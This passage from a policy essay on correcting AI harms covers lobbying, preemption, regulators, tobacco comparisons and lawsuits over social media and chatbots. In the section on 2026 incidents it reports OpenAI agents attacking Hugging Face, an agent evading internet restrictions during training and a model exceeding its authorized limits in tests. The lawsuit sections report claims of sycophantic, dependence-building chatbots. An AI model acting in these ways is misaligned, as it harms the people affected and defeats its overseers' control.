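The two sides also need different things from Congress. A new law has to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and in the Senate it usually needs 60 of 100 votes. Opponents can stop it at any one of these points. Access to a few well-placed members may therefore help Leading the Future more than the 41 wins suggest, while ten victories may bring Public First no legislation. Public opinion works against the opponents, since two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll expected AI to do society more harm than good. Congress could still fail to act, but its members would now risk losing votes as well as donations.

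### Preemption and the states

States have passed AI laws while Congress has not agreed on a general one, so the industry's opponents have reason to fear federal preemption, which could close many channels for correction at once. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as a ban on state regulation, which is inaccurate because a president can't repeal a state's law by order.

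State laws have continued to advance. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers must register from November 2026. At the midterms, 43 cities voted to restrict the building of data centers. But political pressure for federal preemption of state laws remains, and the next Congress could try again.

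There are good arguments for a single national standard. Without one, a company that operates in every state might have to follow up to 50 sets of rules, and a strong federal law could protect people in states that have no rules of their own. But the value of a federal law depends on whether it replaces the state duties it removes with real ones. The danger is a law like the 1965 one on cigarette warnings, which required only a mild warning and barred states from requiring a stronger one on the packs.

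### Responses to the incidents of 2026

Governments and companies responded to this year's incidents within months. The most serious incident was in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In September Senator Josh Hawley began investigating OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

On 30 September an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so it isn't simply a response to the attack. It shows that the FTC is willing to ask questions, but whether the agency is willing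 to act will be clear only when it brings a case or drops the matter.

The day before the FTC's confirmation, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could let the government appear to have acted, as the tobacco industry's voluntary agreements did in Britain. The auditors could make this accord different, because any findings they publish could supply the evidence for a binding law. But a signatory that dislikes an auditor's report can leave without penalty.

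The developers also stopped some of their own work. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after one of OpenAI's agents evaded internet restrictions during training, the company said it would pause training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

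These pauses show that companies can still correct a problem quickly, even when doing so significantly hurts them. But as with GPT-4o, the companies wanted the problem fixed, because an agent that breaks out of a company's systems endangers the company. The companies also decide when a pause ends. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

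### Regulators that use AI

Regulators are also becoming customers of the industry. ProPublica reported in *Government by AI?* (2026) that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft transport regulations with Google's Gemini. The plan doesn't show that the department depends on Gemini or that Gemini has changed a rule. It would be more worrying if an agency used Gemini to write rules for Google's AI. Finke and Casper found no favoritism toward Google in Google's models, but they tested how the models discussed news stories, and small biases in a legal draft might be harder to notice.

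The comment study gives some idea of how well AI would do on a related task. Tran and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the evidence cited in public comments. Measured against human readers' results on a test set, Gemini found about 90% of the sentences that cited a source but only 81% of the footnotes and references. The researchers then used Claude Opus 5 to classify the sources that simpler methods could not. They kept the half of its answers that it marked as high-confidence and classified the rest by hand. They checked 623 of the answers they had kept, and 620 were correct.

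AI can help an agency read thousands of comments accurately if people do a lot of checking. An agency that bought the software to save on staff is the most likely to skip the checking. It would then miss some of the evidence without knowing which, and the people who submitted that evidence would have no way to find out.

### Blocking rules and writing them

People accuse the AI industry of two opposite kinds of regulatory capture. One charge is that companies weaken or block rules that would protect the public. The other is that the leading companies want strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Dickinson makes this second charge against large technology firms, applying Stigler's old argument about airlines and other regulated industries.

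The first charge has more evidence. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more about weak or absent rules than about excessive ones. Some described specific attempts to weaken the EU's AI Act, for example through a broad exemption for open-source models. In July 2026 the EU postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems, the first of them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Industry had called for the EU to simplify the act, and Birhane and colleagues say the European Commission took up this call uncritically. But the law that postponed the duties also added bans on AI-generated sexual images of children and on AI-generated intimate imagery, so the legislature doesn't appear to have lost the ability to act against AI companies.

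Critics can also reasonably ask whether AI companies that support regulation want safety or protection from competitors. Anthropic is paying for a campaign for stricter rules that it would have to follow but could probably afford, and OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September. However, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology firms have very rarely lobbied for rules that keep rivals out, although large ones have used existing rules to their advantage. It argues that the greater danger is that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, teachers and media companies, could capture a regulator and use it to hold AI back.

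Accusing rivals of capturing AI policy can itself be a lobbying tactic. Wei and colleagues note that companies and investors who make this accusation often have something to gain from it. It is more useful to look at which companies a rule would burden. A license that every developer needs would favor large companies. But a reporting duty that applies only to models costing more than a high threshold would fall almost entirely on the leading companies, so it is hard to argue that a leading company lobbying for one is trying to exclude competitors.

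Both charges can be true, whether of different companies or of one company at different times. Blocking a rule is the more serious problem for society's ability to correct AI harms, because it leaves the harm in place. A rule that burdens small rivals may still reduce the harm, even if it costs consumers money and makes the leading companies harder to challenge.

### How far the tobacco comparison holds

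The tobacco industry used several of the same methods, including relying on friendly legislators, funding universities, making voluntary promises and calling for more research. The two industries differ mainly in how united they have been and how much we know about their motives. The tobacco companies kept a common position for decades, until Liggett broke with them in the 1990s. AI companies and their executives are already funding opposite sides of the same elections, and some of their leaders publicly describe their own products as dangerous. There is much less evidence of the AI companies' intent, because nobody has yet obtained an archive of their internal documents comparable to tobacco's.

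Political influence does poorly on the first of the three tests, whether the harm itself causes the loss of capacity. AI profits help pay for lobbying, but most of them don't come from any particular harm, and much of the election money came from wealthy individuals. The US Congress was also slow and divided before chatbots existed.

On the second test, the losses are not large enough to stop correction. States have passed laws, some of the lawmakers who wrote them have won election to Congress, and the FTC is investigating. The lack of a general federal law is better evidence that correction has been delayed than that it has been stopped, and some of that delay would have occurred without lobbying.

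The third test is whether any other channel is left, and at present there are several, including the states, federal agencies and foreign governments. Federal preemption is the most likely way for that to change. A weak federal law that overrode the states could prevent dozens of legislatures from acting on the problem, and the Senate's 60-vote threshold would then make that law hard to repeal. People who were harmed could still sue under ordinary injury and consumer law, unless Congress overrode those claims as well.

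## The court record of suits over social media and chatbots

People are already suing under those laws, first over social media and more recently over chatbots. Courts matter for correcting these harms because a single family or state attorney general can start a case and a judge has to rule on it, whereas a bill in Congress can die without a vote. Discovery also gives plaintiffs internal documents that a company would not have published. The social media cases are further along, with several verdicts and a very large settlement, so they are the best guide to what suits over chatbots might achieve.

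### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of suits in which young people blame social media companies for their mental health problems. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old Californian known in court as Kaley or KGM, alleged that Meta, YouTube, Snap and TikTok had addicted her as a child and caused her anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial.

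Her lawyers had to get around Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields online companies from liability for what their users post. As ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) explains, they sued over the platforms' design instead, including autoplay and feeds that never end. For example, a girl who spends hours each night watching strangers' videos about dieting can't sue the platform over the videos, because other people made them, but she can argue that the company built the feature that kept starting the next one. Design and content can't be fully separated, since autoplay does no harm without something to play, and the companies' lawyers objected repeatedly that the evidence was straying into content.

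Internal documents helped show what the companies knew. Duffy reports in *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* that Meta had decided to allow "beauty" filters, which alter a user's appearance, even though employees and 18 experts had raised concerns that they could be harmful. Kaley testified that she still spent long hours using filters.

The two sides also disagreed about what had caused her problems. Meta blamed Kaley's difficult childhood, and her lawyer, Mark Lanier, answered that this gave the companies more reason to protect her. YouTube's records showed that she used it only briefly each day, but Lanier said she had often watched without logging in.

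After deliberating for more than eight days, the jurors found that both companies had designed their platforms negligently, knew that the design was dangerous, failed to warn of the risks and caused Kaley substantial harm. They awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. They put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube's owner, Google, owes $1.8 million.

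The trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta and YouTube appealed in July. Meta maintains that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". YouTube argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). An appeals court ruling against the design theory would weaken thousands of other claims.

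### New Mexico and the settlement with the states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for young users. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then asked a judge to declare the platforms a public nuisance, a claim states traditionally bring over conduct such as polluting waterways. Judge Bryan Biedscheid agreed in August. Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that he ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teen mental health and to change how its platforms treat young users for the next five years.

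His order also requires Meta to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualized conversations with children in New Mexico. Meta says it will appeal.

However, Biedscheid refused to order changes to Meta's algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because such an order might violate Meta's First Amendment right to free speech. Kaley's lawyers had based their case on some of the same features. A court may therefore be able to make a company pay for a harmful design but not make it change the design. A settlement can include design changes that a court couldn't order, because the company agrees to them.

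Later that month Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion over ten years. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that some reports give a total of $18 billion because Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion. Four of the states had been trying their case in a federal court in Oakland, California, for less than two weeks. The judge approved the main settlement within hours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

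For users under 18, Meta must set a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block both apps between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift these restrictions. Meta must also mute most notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default, ban cosmetic surgery filters, interrupt continuous scrolling every 15 minutes, and offer a feed that isn't personalized.

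About $5 billion of the money depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta has publicly urged them to join, even though it would then pay more and face stricter limits itself. Meta loses less from a time limit if teenagers can't simply move to another app. Teenagers might benefit too. The students Bursztyn and colleagues studied feared being the only ones without TikTok, and each would miss less if every major app had a limit.

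The enforcement terms are weaker than the design changes. *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (Rossini, 2026) notes that the annual audits last only five of the ten years, and that the time limits also last only five years unless the rivals join. The auditor can see internal documents and report to the states, and Meta must draw up a plan to fix any serious weakness, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes one expert who thinks the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then have to rely on Meta's own account of whether the changes worked, much as ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI's account of what caused the sycophancy.

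### Suits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion app Character.AI, alleging that its chatbot contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, in an important early ruling on chatbots, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas in its conversations, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

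If a chatbot is a product, its maker can be liable for a defect even if it wasn't careless, whereas someone suing over a service generally has to prove negligence. But Conway was one trial judge making a preliminary decision, and she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court could consider the question.

Most of the newer suits are against OpenAI, and California courts are handling many of them in one coordinated proceeding. One of the latest comes from the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about life and death over three months. They also allege that OpenAI alerted nobody after he asked the chatbot about ending his life, 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over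 death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

In another case, relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg allege that ChatGPT fed the delusions that led him to kill his mother and himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge ruled in April that their suit could continue alongside a separate one in state court on behalf of his mother's estate. The judge decided only whether both suits could run at once, not whether the allegations are true.

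On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent. They also cite its admissions about the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa has added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. None of the suits against OpenAI has yet produced a verdict.

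Section 230 may protect chatbots less than it protects social media, because it covers content that somebody else provides and a chatbot composes its own answers. Free speech could be a stronger defense. Biedscheid thought that ordering changes to a recommendation algorithm might violate the First Amendment, and a company can argue that ordering changes to a model's answers would too.

Proving that a chatbot caused a particular injury will also be difficult, since many users were already in trouble when they turned to it. According to the complaint, Soelberg had struggled with alcohol abuse. Unlike smokers, plaintiffs have a written record of what the product told the victim and when, but it can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. The attorneys general may partly avoid this problem, because a claim that OpenAI misled the public about safety doesn't require proving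 what caused any one death.

### What could weaken the courts

The social media companies have so far avoided a second verdict like Kaley's. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reports that later plaintiffs chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. In late October a court began choosing jurors for the trial of a suit by two other teenagers, and the heads of Meta, Instagram and Snap were due to testify. Meta had already settled with one of the teenagers and now settled with the other. *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap then settled with both.

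The first school district due for trial, in rural Kentucky, settled too. The *Tech Oversight Project Statement on Big Tech’s MDL Settlement* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the companies, notes that the companies had chosen this district's case to go first. It said in May that the next federal school district trial, in Tucson's suit, would be in January 2027.

Settling is often best for an injured person, who gets money without years of appeals. But these were test cases, which lawyers use to estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. When a company settles the cases that threaten it most, lawyers have little basis for valuing the rest. Settlements can also keep evidence from the public. Rossini argues that the documents and testimony from Oakland, including evidence about Meta's research on young users, will now remain only partly public. The 1998 tobacco settlement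 was better in this respect because it required the companies to release documents.

Arbitration clauses could keep more cases out of public view. Many consumer contracts send disputes to a private arbitrator, with no jury and usually no public record. If courts enforced such a clause against people injured by a chatbot, outsiders might never learn that several of them had reported the same fault. However, such a clause doesn't bind an attorney general who never agreed to it, and children can often get out of contracts they have signed.

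A legislature could also limit liability directly, as Congress did with Section 230. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes that AI developers certified by private bodies get protection from suits over their customers' misuse. This might be a fair exchange if certification were demanding, but if a certifier were lax, people harmed by the misuse would lose one of the main ways to challenge the developer.

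Of these threats, only judges' own use of AI comes from the technology itself. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew orders containing serious errors, such as invented quotations. They later told the Senate that an intern had used ChatGPT on one and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other. Lawyers in the cases noticed the mistakes quickly because each side had a strong reason to check the order. They would be less likely to notice an AI summary that was accurate but slightly favorable to one side. The biases that Finke and Casper found would be particularly worrying if a judge used a company's model to help decide a case against that company.

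### Is this a "Big Tobacco moment"?

Many people have compared the Meta settlement to the tobacco settlements of the 1990s, and the comparison is partly right. Harvard Gazette's *Will Meta settlement reduce physical, mental health risks for young users?* (2026) describes the Meta settlement as apparently the largest state consumer protection settlement apart from the tobacco settlements.

Courts have acted much faster on social media and chatbots than they did on tobacco. A jury first awarded damages over a smoker's death in 1988, 38 years after the 1950 research linking smoking to lung cancer, and an appeals court overturned the award. If we count from 2017, when a widely publicized study linked teenagers' screen time to symptoms of depression, the first social media verdict took about eight years. The eight states sued OpenAI less than four years after it released ChatGPT. But the evidence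 in 1950 was much stronger than the evidence in 2017, and researchers still disagree about how much social media harms the average teenager, so courts may have moved faster partly because they acted on weaker evidence.

The payments look much smaller next to Meta's profit. The table shows how long Meta would take to earn each amount, based on the quarterly profit of about $16 billion that Texas Public Radio reported in August.

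| Case (all 2026) | Meta's payment | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Kaley | $4.2 million | 34 minutes |
| New Mexico, child safety verdict | $375 million | 2 days |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | $567 million | 3 days |
| Settlements with the states | Up to $18 billion over ten years | 102 days |
| New Mexico, privacy | $25 billion | 142 days |

The last case concerned Meta's statements about users' data and harmful content, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Meta has said it will appeal. Its shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement, according to Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*.

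Individual suits could still be expensive together. If Meta paid $4.2 million in each of the more than 3,300 cases in California's state courts, the total would be about $14 billion, though many of those plaintiffs would probably win less or lose.

Rossini calculates that the $17 billion settlement comes to roughly 1% of Meta's expected revenue over the decade. In 1998, the tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years. Americans were then spending very roughly $50 billion a year on cigarettes, so the payments were closer to 16% of sales. The comparison is loose because Meta's revenue is worldwide. The tobacco companies raised their prices to cover the cost, which discouraged smoking. Meta's apps are free, so its payments won't discourage anyone from using them, and any benefit to teenagers will have to come mainly from the design changes and the programs that the money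 pays for.

### Harms without a plaintiff

Lawsuits work best when there is an identifiable victim, a serious injury and a company that could have prevented it. A harm spread thinly over many people is much harder to bring to court. Suppose a chatbot raised the number of severely depressed teenagers in a state from 1,000 to 1,200. Each of the 1,200 would have only a one in six chance of being among the 200 cases it caused, so none of them could show from these statistics alone that the chatbot probably caused their illness. A smoker with lung cancer doesn't have this problem, because smoking raises the risk of the disease so much.

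A state can sometimes sue over the total harm. Biedscheid compared Meta to a factory whose pollution spreads, and counted the burden on schools, hospitals and the police as part of the harm. In the privacy case, jurors found more than 43 million violations by counting the audience for each misleading statement, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25bn to New Mexico* (2026). Meta's lawyer objected that the jurors had not found that any New Mexican had heard the statements or suffered from them. If the penalty survives appeal, it will be good evidence that a court can punish a company for deceiving a large audience without identifying a victim.

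Damage to institutions is even harder to sue over, because there may be no deception and nobody at fault. If lawful AI-written comments swamped an agency, or the agency lost its expertise to AI, it is unclear whom anyone would sue. The eight states' suits mention harm to critical thinking, but a court would struggle to set damages for it or decide how OpenAI should repair it.

### The three tests

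Most of the threats to courts fail the first test, because the harm from AI doesn't cause them. Companies relied on private settlements, arbitration and Section 230 before chatbots became popular. Judges' use of AI is the exception, but few errors are known, and the judges withdrew both orders.

On the second test, the loss of capacity is not large enough to stop correction. Courts and attorneys general have obtained design changes that Congress could have required years ago. The evidence is firmer for social media than for chatbots, whose makers have not yet faced a comparable verdict. Appeals could still undo much of this correction.

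The harms that courts handle well can also be addressed outside court. James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the Meta settlement partly to legislation pending in California, so pressure from lawmakers may have helped the states in court. Courts may be of little use against damage to institutions. Correcting it would then depend mostly on legislatures and agencies, which are among the institutions at risk.
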